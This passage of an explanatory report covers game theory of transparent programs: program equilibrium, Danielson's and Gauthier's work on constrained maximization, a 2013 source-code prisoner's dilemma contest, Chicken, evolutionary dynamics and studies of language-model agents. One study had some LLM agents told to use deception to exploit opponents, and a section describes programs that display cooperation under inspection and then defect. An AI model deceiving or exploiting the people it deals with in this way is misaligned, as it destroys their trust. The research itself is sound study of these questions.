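A program that cooperated would get 2. More generally, defecting yields 1 + 2ε, so cooperation is the better reply whenever ε is below one half. Two copies of the simulating program are therefore in program equilibrium. Because the simulating program occasionally cooperates with the defector, it averages 0.9 against it, slightly less than the 1 FairBot would get.

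Oesterheld compares this program to tit for tat, with the outright cooperation corresponding to the first round. The threshold is also the same: in the repeated game described at the start, cooperating with tit for tat was better than defecting when the chance of another round was above one half, and here cooperating is better when the chance of another simulation is above one half. But only the simulating program's final move earns a payoff. There are no later rounds in which it could benefit from cooperating, so when it cooperates with a cooperator it gives up the 3 it could have had. By Gauthier's standard this is a real constraint, even though the program works like tit for tat.

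Oesterheld generalized the method to any strategy for a repeated two-player game that responds only to the opponent's last move. The resulting program is exactly as exploitable as the strategy it came from. The method fails with three players because, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explain in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, each simulation would have to run each of two other programs with probability 1 − ε. That produces 2 − 2ε new simulations on average, or 1.8 when ε is 0.1, so the number of simulations keeps growing.

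Simulating and proof-based programs can cooperate with each other. Oesterheld explained this to Filan using a simplified proof-based program, which cooperates if it can prove that "if I cooperate, the other program cooperates". This is easy to prove when the other program is the simulating one, which either cooperates outright or copies its opponent's move. The proof-based program therefore cooperates, and the simulating program copies it. Programmers who have never communicated can use these different methods and still get 2 points each.

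Like FairBot and the conditional cooperator, the simulating program cooperates with unconditional cooperators. Oesterheld considers this difficult to fix. To exploit them, the program would also have to test how the opponent responds to defection. With two simulations at each level, the number of simulations would grow as it does when there is a third player.

### The 2013 contest

In 2013 Alex Mennen organized a contest on the online forum LessWrong with a prize of half a bitcoin. Each person could submit one program, written as a single function in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp. Each program received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return a move. It played every other program once but did not play a copy of itself. If it crashed or ran out of time, it got the payoff for cooperating, while its opponent got the payoff for facing a defector.

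According to *Prisoner’s dilemma tournament results*, there were 21 entries, and the three highest scorers all ignored their opponents' code and moved at random. The winner, Margaret Sy, had written a program that usually defected. But a single round against each opponent left a great deal to luck. Three entrants had submitted identical unconditional cooperators, which scored 24, 26 and 28. One reader therefore ran the whole contest another hundred times and averaged the scores:

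| Entrant | Behaviour | Contest score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Margaret Sy** | Random, mostly defecting | 39 | 34.95 |
| **rpglover64** | Random, half and half | 38 | 32.03 |
| **THE BLACK KNIGHT** | Random, half and half | 36 | 32.48 |
| **selbram** | Defected in every contest game | 34 | 36.15 |
| **Quinn** | Cooperated only with the unconditional cooperators | 33 | 37.08 |

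Quinn's program moved up to first place. It defected against every program except the unconditional cooperators, first waiting nine seconds so that any opponent trying to simulate it would run out of time. This nearly reverses Danielson's advice, since Quinn's program cooperated with the only players it could have exploited safely.

Simulation can mispredict a random program, which may cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the actual game. One entrant's program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that used Scheme's standard command for running code. Some of the more elaborate programs were designed to cooperate with unconditional cooperators so that they might pass the tests of other elaborate programs, but there turned out to be few of those.

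The result is therefore weak evidence against conditional cooperation as a policy, which succeeds only with willing partners. This field contained few of them, and no program could score points by playing its own copy. The contest does show that writing a working conditional cooperator is much harder than describing one. Danielson had written all the programs in his tournament, so they could at least read one another.

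Filan took part in a later contest on the forecasting site Manifold, where entrants wrote short JavaScript programs and could bet on the winner. Each person could submit up to three programs, so a program's score could depend more on its author's other entries than on its own rule. Filan realized afterwards that it would have been better to write two helpers that cooperated with a favourite and defected against everyone else, and then bet on the favourite.

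### Programs written by language models

Language models can now both read and write such programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models understand strategies from their code. They showed models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 per cent of the programs when the researchers removed comments and disguised the names of the strategies, and 84 per cent when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. As in the 2013 contest, programs that used randomness were harder to predict.

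A reciprocal cooperator needs to know both how a program responds to cooperation and whether it would punish defection. A model's correct answer to the question establishes only the first.

In a second experiment, two agents running the model Kimi K2 each wrote a Python program to play the dilemma. The programs received each other's code and played ten rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each agent then saw the other's program and the results, and could rewrite its own program. They did this ten times in each of ten independent runs. Some agents were told only to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

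Agents of all three types generally scored highest when paired with the cooperative type. The other two types exploited the cooperative agents, but only moderately. The cooperative agents mostly wrote programs that defended against whatever the opponent had tried in the previous version. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to project how a mixed population would change, and found that a population of only cooperative agents and a population of only deceptive agents were both stable.

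The programs used the opponent's code most in the first version. This use then fell sharply, and the agents turned to simple rules like tit for tat that respond to earlier moves. The agents were still adapting to each other, since only about a tenth of the later programs showed no link to the opponent's previous version. But they now read the opponent's code themselves between games instead of submitting programs that read it.

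This was a sensible simplification because each game had ten rounds, so a program could learn what it needed from its opponent's moves. Tit for tat had probably also appeared many times in the models' training data. Because the rounds were repeated, the experiment didn't test the one-shot cooperation that interested Danielson.

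## Costly information, adaptable players and the game of Chicken

In the tournament described so far, every program kept the rule its author had given it, read its opponents' code for free and played only the prisoner's dilemma. The third part of *Artificial Morality*, "Flexibility, Information and Acquiescence", relaxes these assumptions. Its chapters cover players that can change their principles, the cost of finding out about others, and Chicken, a game in which a player does worse by fighting a defector than by giving way.

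According to the publisher's summary of the book, the moral robots did better than amoral competitors in both Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, but the summary gives no scores. The figures below are illustrations calculated from the rules and payoffs, not Danielson's data.

### Players that change their principles

An adaptable player tests several principles on the players it meets, or copies one that is working well for another player, instead of using a single principle in all its games. The publisher's summary presents this testing and copying as a step beyond Gauthier. The language-model agents that rewrote their programs between games were adaptable in this sense.

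Suppose Bill's program can adopt any of the four principles in the earlier field, but can't change again before it moves. It adopts defection against both unconditional players, getting 3 from the cooperator and 1 from the defector. It gets 2 from a conditional cooperator by cooperating, and 2 from a reciprocal cooperator by adopting conditional cooperation. The total is 8, the same as the reciprocal cooperator scored, and Bill didn't need to know in advance that reciprocal cooperation was a good idea.

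If Rose's program is adaptable too, each program waits for the other to adopt a principle, so one of them has to go first. If Bill's program adopts defection, Rose's will defect too and Bill gets 1. If it adopts conditional cooperation, Rose's best reply is to cooperate and both get 2. So in a prisoner's dilemma, an adaptable opponent gives Bill a reason to commit to a conditional principle, which is Gauthier's argument in a slightly different form.

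But Rose has to be sure that the commitment will last. Bill's program could display conditional cooperation while she inspects it and then switch to defection. This deception fails if the program is transparent, because Rose can also read the code that governs the switch. However, she then has to judge how the program picks its principles as well as the principle it currently holds. According to *Rational Choice for Machines*, Danielson came to think that a player's success depends on how it chooses its principles.

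Copying could also help reciprocal cooperators, who have trouble recognizing one another when their code differs. Suppose 30 per cent of players use one version and 10 per cent use each of seven others. Players with the common version average 1.3 points per game and the rest average 1.1. If everyone copies the highest scorer's code, all the players become identical and average 2 points.

But a player who copies the highest scorer will copy a defector if a defector is winning. Suppose three unconditional cooperators, one unconditional defector and one conditional cooperator all play each other, and each also plays a copy of itself. The defector scores 11 and the conditional cooperator 9. If all five players then copy the defector, they each get 1 point per game.

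### When inspection has a price

Reading or running another program takes computing time, which unconditional players save. Let *c* be the cost of inspecting one opponent, in points. Take a population of 60 per cent conditional cooperators, 20 per cent unconditional cooperators and 20 per cent unconditional defectors. The average payoffs per game are:

| | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 1.6 |
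| **Unconditional defector** | 1.4 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 1.8 − *c* |

As *c* rises, the conditional cooperator first stops beating the unconditional cooperator, at 0.2, and then stops beating the defector, at 0.4.

These two cooperators get the same payoff from everyone except defectors, against whom the conditional cooperator gets P and the unconditional one gets S. If *d* is the share of defectors, the conditional cooperator's lead over the unconditional one is

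*d*(P − S) − *c*.

Inspection protects a player against defectors. When 5 per cent of the population are defectors, it is worth at most 0.05 points per game, and when there are none it is worth nothing.

Inspection keeps its value among reciprocal cooperators. If they replace the conditional cooperators in this population, they average 2 − *c*, defectors still average 1.4, and unconditional cooperators average only 0.4. The reciprocal cooperators now outscore the defectors as long as *c* is below 0.6. Even in a population without defectors, a player who avoids the cost by cooperating with everybody gets 0 from each reciprocal cooperator. This would give Danielson another reply to the "moral monster" charge, since the reciprocal cooperators' harshness stops other players from trusting everybody and leaving the inspection to someone else.

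But the reciprocal cooperator runs two tests, so it averages 2 − 2*c* if each test lowers its payoff by *c*. A conditional cooperator that joins this population runs only one test and averages 1.8 − *c*, so it does better when *c* is greater than 0.2.

### The game of Chicken

In Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses face. If neither swerves, both may die. Swerving counts as cooperation and driving straight on as defection. The order of the payoffs is T > R > S > P, so the worst result is now mutual defection instead of cooperating alone. With the same four numbers as before, one player's payoffs are:

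| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 (R) | 1 (S) |
| **Defect** | 3 (T) | 0 (P) |

Philipps agrees with Danielson that Chicken matters as much to law and morality as the prisoner's dilemma. It fits competitors who can ruin each other, where the first to back down is at a disadvantage. It also fits some common goods, such as a dike that protects the fields of two Dutch farmers when a storm tide is coming. One farmer working alone can save the dike but loses a lot of time, while the other gains by staying away. If both stay away, the sea floods both farms.

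Defection no longer dominates cooperation. It still earns one point more against a cooperator, but against a defector it earns one point less. The four programs from the earlier tournament would make the same moves in Chicken, because nothing in their rules refers to the payoffs, but they would score differently:

| | Total in the prisoner's dilemma | Total in Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 4 | 6 |
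| **Unconditional defector** | 6 | 3 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 7 | 6 |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 8 | 7 |

The unconditional defector drops to last place because it ends up in mutual defection with every program except the unconditional cooperator. The conditional cooperator is no longer ahead of the unconditional cooperator, because it now loses a point when it retaliates.

These totals seem to favor moral players, but a fair test in Chicken has to include a straightforward maximizer as the amoral rival. Such a player always defects in the prisoner's dilemma, so an unconditional defector can stand in for it there. In Chicken, it defects against cooperators and cooperates with defectors, so the unconditional defector is no longer the right rival.

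### Promises, threats and bullies

Philipps classifies players by how they answer cooperation and defection, and gives each type a different name in each game:

| Answer to cooperation | Answer to defection | In the prisoner's dilemma | In Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | The Naive | The Soft |
| Cooperate | Defect | The Reliable | The Righteous |
| Defect | Cooperate | The Inconsistent | The Bully |
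| Defect | Defect | The Cautious | The Tough |

The names differ because a player has to influence the other differently in each game. Philipps argues that promises work best in the prisoner's dilemma and threats in Chicken. A promise is mainly about what the speaker will do, while a threat is mainly about what will happen to the other person. If Bill threatens to defect in a prisoner's dilemma, Rose will defect too. If he makes the same threat in Chicken and she believes it, she does best to cooperate.

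We can see how much this changes by going back to the adaptable player. Suppose Bill settles on a principle first, and Rose then makes the move that pays her best. Bill's payoffs are:

| Bill's principle | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 0 | 1 |
| **Imitate** | 2 | 2 |
| **Do the opposite** | 0 | 1 |
| **Always defect** | 1 | 3 |

A conditional principle still earns him 2 in Chicken, but plain defection now earns him 3, because Rose adapts to it. Her flexibility helped them both in the prisoner's dilemma, but in Chicken it makes her easy to exploit. She would be safer with a principle she could not change.

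The Bully defects against cooperators and cooperates with defectors. This would be irrational in a prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating with a defector gives a payoff of 0. In Chicken, it is the best reply to any player whose move is already fixed, so a straightforward maximizer plays as a Bully.

When Bill and Rose are both bullies, however, their rules don't settle what they do:

| Bill's move | Rose's move | Do the moves fit both rules? |
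|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | No, each should be tough with a soft player |
| Cooperate | Defect | Yes |
| Defect | Cooperate | Yes |
| Defect | Defect | No, each should be soft with a tough player |

Two reciprocal cooperators in a prisoner's dilemma also face two consistent outcomes, but both prefer mutual cooperation. In Chicken, Bill and Rose want different outcomes, because whoever defects gets 3 and the other gets 1. Philipps's default rule would give them 2 each, but both would have to break their own rule. They could keep to their rule by tossing a coin to decide who swerves, which also gives each 2 on average.

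Philipps notes that one bully can escape the stalemate by moving up a level and responding to the other player's rule instead of the other player's move. His second-level bully is tough with a plain bully, who then gives way, and soft with the Righteous, who won't. Its rule differs from the reciprocal cooperator's in a single entry:

| The other player's rule | Reciprocal cooperator's move | Second-level bully's move | Payoffs to each in Chicken |
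|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | Defect | Defect | 3 and 3 |
| **Imitate** | Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 and 2 |
| **Do the opposite** | Defect | Defect | 3 and 3 |
| **Always defect** | Defect | Cooperate | 0 and 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma the payoffs in the last row would be 1 and 0, and the reciprocal cooperator would be ahead. A designer gets the reciprocal cooperator by writing down the most profitable response to every first-level rule in the prisoner's dilemma. The same self-interested reasoning, which led Danielson to reciprocal cooperation, produces a more sophisticated bully in Chicken, where the two lowest payoffs change places. If the plain bully also moves up a level, the two are in a stalemate again.

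Philipps finds Chicken morally disturbing for this reason. He has mixed feelings even about the Righteous, who takes the place of the Reliable. He compares this player to a driver who enters an intersection on a green light even though another car is coming from the side.

### Giving way or fighting back

A player who acquiesces in Chicken accepts a payoff of 1 to avoid getting 0. This rewards the player who wouldn't give way and makes toughness a good policy for others to adopt. Danielson followed his chapter on Chicken with one on discrimination, fairness and sanctions. The topics belong together because defecting against a defector gains a point in the prisoner's dilemma but loses one in Chicken, so punishing an unfair player in Chicken requires a sacrifice.

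A single Tough player entering a population of Soft and Righteous players gets 3 from each Soft player and 0 from each Righteous one, while the residents get 2 from one another. The Tough player therefore does worse than the residents if more than a third of the population are Righteous. But if Tough players make up a share *d* of the population, then by the earlier formula, *d*(P − S), the Righteous score *d* points per game less than the Soft, who benefit from the punishment without giving up points to inflict it. If inspection also uses up points, the Righteous fall further behind. A self-interested player would prefer to be Soft and leave the punishing to the Righteous.

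Gauthier changed his mind about whether it can be rational to carry out a threat that would leave the threatener worse off. He had defended nuclear deterrence by arguing that if it is rational to make a threat, it is rational to carry it out. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, shows where this kind of reasoning can lead with an example of two transparent people on a desert island. One becomes a threat-fulfiller to enslave the other, who becomes a threat-ignorer to stay free. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. If it is rational to act on any disposition that it was rational to acquire, the second person should refuse and die. Gauthier once accepted this conclusion.

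Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, proposed a stricter test, under which honouring a commitment is rational only if it leaves you better off than if you had never made the commitment. He applied the test to two stories about farmers. In the first, a farmer gets help with his harvest by sincerely assuring his neighbour that he will help in return. Once he has been helped, he would do better not to return the help, but returning it still leaves him better off than harvesting alone. With the usual payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, he gets 2 instead of 1.

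The second story resembles Chicken. Two farms share a lane, and the farmer at the far end wants to stop helping to maintain it, knowing that the nearer farmer needs it anyway. The nearer farmer threatens to let the lane fall into disrepair. If the threat fails and he carries it out, he has no usable lane, which is worse for him than maintaining it alone (a payoff of 0 instead of 1 in Chicken). Unlike an assurance, which has to be honoured when it has worked, a threat has to be carried out only when it has failed. Gauthier concluded that carrying out such a threat is normally irrational, and that a rational person therefore can't sincerely make it.

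He made an exception for policies. A firm that retaliates against every competitor that cuts prices may lose money in a particular case, yet do better overall than if it had never adopted the policy. This exception matters for Danielson's players because each program is a policy used against many opponents. A Tough program that meets eight Soft players and crashes with two Righteous ones scores 24, while an unconditional cooperator would score 20 against the same ten. Gauthier's revised test therefore rules out the isolated threat but still allows a tough program, as long as enough of its opponents give way.

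MacIntosh thinks the distinction between assurances and threats is mistaken. He argues that both of Gauthier's theories end up implying, like the standard theory, that it is not rational to carry out either assurances or threats, and that under a correct theory it would be rational to carry out both.

Danielson's claim that moral players outperform amoral ones can survive in Chicken, but only in a weak sense. Against an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector and a conditional cooperator, the second-level bully scores 3, 1 and 2, for a total of 6. The plain bully totals 5, because the conditional cooperator sees that the bully would answer cooperation with defection, and so defects first. The reciprocal cooperator also totals 5, and the conditional cooperator 4. The second-level bully is a constrained player by Gauthier's standard, since it settles for 2 with the conditional cooperator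 when defecting against that player's cooperation would have brought 3. But it accepts this constraint only towards players who would fight back, and it gives way to the unconditional defector, which treats everybody badly.

In a later chapter, *Which Games Should Constrained Maximizers Play?* (2001), Danielson acknowledged that some critics find constrained maximization less demanding than morality requires. He suggested responding with a pragmatic theory, under which one could choose the best of several approaches to a difficult interaction, including some that aren't moral.

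Philipps concludes instead that lawmakers may have more reason to intervene in Chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma, because fewer kinds of behaviour in Chicken are both moral and rational. With the payoffs used here, any fine above 1 point for defecting would make cooperation the better move whatever the other player does. Such a fine is Hobbes's solution again, and Danielson had complained at the start of his book that economics was busy "finding institutional replacements for morality".

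## What happened when the populations were allowed to evolve

Danielson wrote the entrants in his first tournament himself and gave each type the same number of places. One extra unconditional cooperator would have let the defector catch up with the conditional cooperator, and the theory doesn't determine how many unconditional cooperators there should be. The tournament could also only rank the types he entered, which philosophers were already arguing about, and could not produce new ones.

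To let a population evolve, a researcher needs a source of new players and a rule for how common each type becomes. Evolutionary game theory, which studies populations of players with limited rationality, offers several such rules. *A morality evolutionary game theory can model* lists continuous equations, models that move in discrete steps, and agent-based models, in which the computer tracks each player and players interact locally.

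### Breeding new rules

In his chapter of *Modeling Rationality, Morality and Evolution* (1998), Danielson used genetic programming to generate agents. In this technique, the computer starts with random programs built from a stock of tests and moves. It runs them, keeps mostly the high scorers, and makes new programs by swapping pieces between the ones it kept.

One swap could turn Gauthier's conditional cooperator into Danielson's favourite design, the reciprocal cooperator. In an example not taken from Danielson's chapter, the swap replaces the instruction to cooperate with a piece from another program: "defect if the other player would cooperate even when I defect, and otherwise cooperate". This works only if the stock already includes both tests, so whoever chooses the stock still decides which moralities can evolve.

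Philipps does something similar by hand, treating rules as strings of chromosomes. He starts with the two plainest rules, always cooperate and always defect, and writes each as a pair of answers, one to cooperation and one to defection. He then cuts both pairs in the middle and exchanges the second halves:

| | Answer to cooperation | Answer to defection |
|---|---|---|
| **Parent: always cooperate** | Cooperate | Cooperate |
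| **Parent: always defect** | Defect | Defect |
| **Offspring: conditional cooperator** | Cooperate | Defect |
| **Offspring: bully** | Defect | Cooperate |

Next he rewrites the two offspring as second-level rules and crosses them again, this time cutting after the first entry. The last column below, calculated for this report, shows the points each rule earns from one prisoner's dilemma with each of the four first-level rules.

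| | Always cooperate | Imitate | Do the opposite | Always defect | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Parent: conditional cooperator** | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | 8 |
| **Parent: bully** | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | 4 |
| **Offspring: reciprocal cooperator** | Defect | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | 9 |
| **Offspring: its sibling** | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 |

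Philipps thinks the sibling will probably fail, and its score supports his prediction. It defects against imitators, who would have cooperated, and cooperates with players who exploit it.

The two offspring together earn 12 points, as their parents did, because crossing only rearranges the entries. The reciprocal cooperator does well because it inherits the better of its parents' entries in every column. Cutting after the second entry instead would have produced the two unconditional rules again, and cutting after the third would have produced rules that score 7 and 5. Philipps chose the cut that gives Danielson's rule, so his example shows that breeding can produce the rule, but not that selection would favour it.

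Selection could even have ended the process at the first crossing. Against one player who always cooperates and one who always defects, unconditional defection earns 4 points and conditional cooperation only 3. Conditional cooperation does better only when the other players respond to it. Philipps therefore wants newly bred rules to play one another, as in Axelrod's tournaments.

But he does not want to leave the outcome to fitness alone. He thinks people should evaluate the rules by moral concepts from outside the simulation and breed them accordingly, while making sure the rules are robust enough to survive competition. This would be a reasonable way to design good players, but it gives up Danielson's original aim of justifying morality without moral premises.

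### Letting the shares change

*Replicator dynamics* is the standard rule for how common each type becomes. A type's share of the population grows if its average payoff is above the population's average and shrinks if it is below. In the continuous version, the rate of growth is

share × (type's payoff − average payoff).

Axelrod's ecological projection applies the same idea in separate rounds. The philosophers Harms and Skyrms point out that replicator dynamics applies at least as well to cultural evolution as to genetic evolution. A population of programs could change in this way because people copy the programs that score well.

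Let *u*, *d*, *g* and *r* be the shares of unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors, conditional cooperators and reciprocal cooperators. If reciprocal cooperators recognize one another, the usual payoffs give these averages:

| | Average payoff per game |
|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 2(*u* + *g*) |
| **Unconditional defector** | 1 + 2*u* |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 2 − *d* |
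| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 2 − *d* + *u* |

If only the two unconditional types are present, defectors are always one point ahead and take over. With a quarter of the population of each of the four types, the shares change as follows, using separate rounds:

| Round | Unconditional cooperators | Unconditional defectors | Conditional cooperators | Reciprocal cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
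| 1 | 16% | 24% | 28% | 32% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 35% | 46% |
| 5 | 1% | 5% | 40% | 54% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 42% | 58% |

As in the earlier projections, the unconditional cooperators die out first, followed by the defectors. The reciprocal cooperators (Danielson's design) then stop growing relative to the conditional cooperators (Gauthier's), because their lead is *u*, which has almost disappeared by the fifth round. Any mixture of the two designs then stays unchanged, in proportions that depend on the starting shares.

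The starting shares matter even more when morality is rare. In a population of defectors and a few conditional cooperators, the defectors earn 1 and the conditional cooperators earn 1 + *g*, so the cooperators' lead is tiny until they meet one another often. They need twelve rounds to become the majority if they start at 10 per cent of the population, and more than a hundred if they start at 1 per cent. In a real population of fifty players, 1 per cent is less than one player, and even two or three could easily disappear by chance before their advantage had any effect. Gauthier's argument that constrained maximization is never worse than its rival is correct here, but that does little to help a rare disposition spread.

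### Waves of defection

Once the defectors have gone, the share of unconditional cooperators can drift upward among the conditional ones. If unconditional cooperators make up more than half of the population, defectors that return increase their share. We can use replicator dynamics to work out what happens next.

In a population of unconditional cooperators, conditional cooperators and defectors, the conditional cooperators' share grows at the rate *dg*², while the unconditional cooperators' share shrinks at the rate *du*(1 − *g*). Dividing one rate by the other removes *d* and leaves a relation between *u* and *g* alone. It follows that the quantity

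(*u*/*g*)e^(−1/*g*)

stays the same from the moment a few defectors arrive until they have gone again. We can therefore calculate the end of an invasion from its beginning:

| Unconditional cooperators at the start | Defectors at their peak | Unconditional cooperators at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 38% |
| 70% | 20% | 24% |
| 80% | 49% | 7% |
| 90% | 81% | 0.1% |

The remaining players are conditional cooperators in every case. Their share rises throughout because they cooperate with all the cooperators and avoid being exploited by the defectors. The larger the share unconditional cooperators have reached through drift, the more defection spreads and the fewer unconditional cooperators remain afterwards. Their share can then drift upward again.

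So a mixed population can persist for a long time without settling on a fixed composition. It can do so even if some members don't retaliate, as long as conditional cooperators make up at least half of it.

An online textbook from Runestone Academy reports a similar pattern in simulations of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Defectors can invade populations that become too nice, so average niceness rises and falls, though it is generally high. The simulations suggest that there is probably no stable best strategy and that enough retaliation in the population may make up for members who never retaliate. These players respond to earlier moves, while Danielson's respond to code, but in both settings players who punish defectors protect others who don't.

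Deducting *c* points per opponent for inspection, as discussed earlier, makes the population less stable. Unconditional cooperators then gain on conditional ones whenever defectors are rarer than *c*, even without drift. With *c* at 0.1, the three types score the same when 40 per cent of the population are unconditional cooperators, 50 per cent are conditional cooperators and 10 per cent are defectors, but the population doesn't stay at that mix. If defectors rise above 10 per cent, inspection saves more points than it loses, so conditional cooperators gain on unconditional ones. When conditional cooperators pass one half, defectors lose ground to unconditional cooperators. When defectors fall below 10 per cent, inspection loses more points than it saves, so conditional cooperators become rarer and defectors start to gain again.

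In the continuous equations, each cycle near the balanced point is about 2.2 times as large as the one before, and defectors eventually take over. Conditional cooperators can then spread again only if they make up more than a tenth of the population, because each member of a smaller group loses points by inspecting and rarely finds a partner. Cooperation that would last indefinitely without a penalty for inspecting can therefore collapse when the penalty is as little as a tenth of a point.

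### Competition among reciprocal cooperators

In *Competition among cooperators*, Danielson took up a question from economics. David Levine had argued that neither self-interest nor altruism explains how people behave in bargaining and public-goods experiments, because people also seem to care how altruistic the other person is. Rajiv Sethi and E. Somanathan then gave a general account of such reciprocal preferences, many versions of which can survive under evolutionary pressure. They conjectured that fewer would survive once the versions had to compete with one another.

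With our payoffs, a preference can take the place of a rule. Suppose Rose values each of Bill's points at *a* times one of her own. She loses 1 point by handing over her cap and he gains 2, so she hands it over if 2*a* is greater than 1. If *a* is fixed at 0.6, she is an unconditional cooperator. If *a* is 0.6 for altruistic people and 0 for everyone else, she has a reciprocal preference. People can differ in how much altruism they require of others, or in how strongly they respond to it.

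Danielson tested the conjecture with agent-based models written in JScheme, a Lisp dialect that runs on the Java platform. He let agents with different reciprocal preferences evolve in various games, and three kinds of organization emerged.

One was a race to what he called the "moral high ground". An example much simpler than an evolving model shows how such a race could work. Each player has a publicly known standard from 1 to 10, and cooperates only with players whose standard is at least as high as its own. If everyone's standard is 4, everyone gets 2. A newcomer with a standard of 5 defects against all of them while they cooperate with it, so in each game it gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Others copy the newcomer until everyone's standard is 5 and everyone gets 2 again, and then a player with a standard of 6 can do the same. Nobody is better off at the end than at the start, and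 when half the population has moved up a step, the average payoff is only 1.75. In this example, raising its standard only makes a player defect against more of the others.

Danielson also found unstable cycles, in which the prevailing preferences kept changing. Competition between reciprocal preferences caused these cycles, so they occurred without the payoff deduction for inspection in the example above.

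The hierarchies described earlier, in which some cooperators exploited others, appeared when Danielson implemented reciprocal mechanisms. Suppose three versions of a reciprocal cooperator are equally common, and each cooperates with its own copies and exploits the simpler versions. The most elaborate version averages 2.67 points per game, the middle one 1.67 and the simplest 0.67. The population averages 1.67, although every member is a kind of cooperator and would get 2 if they all cooperated.

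Danielson concluded that if reciprocity is a basic mechanism of cooperation, we can expect the interaction that evolves around it to be "complex, non-optimal, and resistant to change." This is much more cautious than his 1988 claim that reciprocal cooperation solves the prisoner's dilemma. Reciprocity does well against the amoral and overly generous players it faced earlier, but here it faces other reciprocal players, and there may be no single version that would be best for all of them to adopt.

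Evolutionary game theorists often worry that their models explain little about real morality. This worry applies more to Danielson's 2002 paper than to his first tournament. In *Artificial Morality* he asked whether moral agents could do better than amoral ones in a well-defined situation, which he could settle with a model whether or not human morality developed the same way. The 2002 paper makes a claim about what to expect wherever reciprocity is a basic mechanism, and that also requires evidence from actual societies.

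### Reputation instead of code

In *Ethics, Prosperity and Society*, Hegde, Agarwal and Rao (2020) let artificial agents judge one another by their conduct. They placed 250 agents on a grid and gave each a fixed level of ethics from 0.1 to 0.9. Neighbours mostly played a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which they could cooperate to any degree, and an agent cooperated more with partners its neighbours thought well of. One time in twenty, an agent could instead give a neighbour 20 units or steal 20, and its level of ethics was the probability that it would give. Most of the agents then heard what it had done and revised their opinion of it.

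The least ethical agents were richer for the first few dozen rounds, but by the end of 1,500 rounds they were far behind, because others cooperated less with agents who had bad reputations. The result depended on how opinions changed. When agents rewarded gifts more than they penalized thefts, unethical agents had a strong incentive to become ethical. With the opposite bias, they might become even less ethical for short-term gain. Hegde and colleagues inferred these incentives from the agents' wealth, since no agent's level of ethics changed during a run.

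An unethical agent in this model can profit before others find it out, whereas others can recognize a transparent defector before the first move. The good conduct that benefits an agent in this model is also partly prudence.

In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) say that simple models of repeated games explain reciprocity elegantly, but argue that using such simple players and environments severely limits how far the results generalize. One response is to use language models as the players.

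### Language-model agents of four moral types

Ziheng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, used the model GPT-5-mini to run agents in a simulated society of hunter-gatherers. The study first circulated in 2025. Each agent needs health points to stay alive. It can gather plants safely, hunt animals alone or with others, share food, send messages, reproduce, rob or fight. Every run began with two agents of each of four types:

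- Universal agents help anyone and harm no one, even when others exploit them.
- Reciprocal agents help those who treat them well in return.
- Kin-focused agents help only their relatives.
- Selfish agents care only about themselves and do not look after their offspring.

Children inherit a parent's type without mutation, so a type that dies out cannot return. Each agent's instructions specify its type, and the agent checks whether its plan fits that type before acting. Like Danielson's programs, the agents therefore have dispositions that they can't simply drop. To test whether the agents kept to their types, the researchers had GPT-5 infer each agent's type from its behaviour, and it was right 89 per cent of the time.

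In three of the four settings, every agent could see a label with each other agent's type. In the fourth the labels were hidden, and agents had to infer types from conduct. The table shows the number of runs in which each type still had living members after 80 steps:

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plentiful food, labels visible** | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
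| **Scarce food, labels visible** | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Less communication, labels visible** | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Labels hidden** | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Mixed populations were common. The eight runs in the first setting ended with fourteen surviving types between them, so at least some runs had more than one.

Ziheng and colleagues conclude that universal and reciprocal morality were the most stable and that selection strongly disfavoured selfishness in every setting, but the counts only partly support this. When food was plentiful and labels visible, reciprocal agents survived no more often than selfish ones, and kin-focused agents did best by accepting help from universal agents and using the surplus for their families. In the next two settings, the reciprocal agents' lead over the universal ones comes from a single run. With only two founders of each type, luck must also have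 had a large effect. The researchers say in their ethics statement that selfish agents may outcompete moral ones when communication is very costly, but the results with less communication suggest the opposite.

The contrast was clearest when labels were hidden, with universal agents surviving in all four runs and selfish agents in none. Universal agents did not need to know whom they were dealing with, and nobody mistook them for enemies. Reciprocal agents sometimes mistook cooperative partners for selfish ones, or selfish partners for cooperative ones. Ziheng and colleagues call this the cost of moral judgment. Like the inspection price above, it affects only players whose conduct depends on what others are like.

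In the replicator model, unconditional cooperators avoid that cost but suffer most from defectors. They were partly protected in the simulated society, because its selfish agents quickly revealed themselves and, when food was scarce, attacked one another first as competitors. When two of Danielson's defectors meet, by contrast, each collects 1 point and neither can remove the other from the game.

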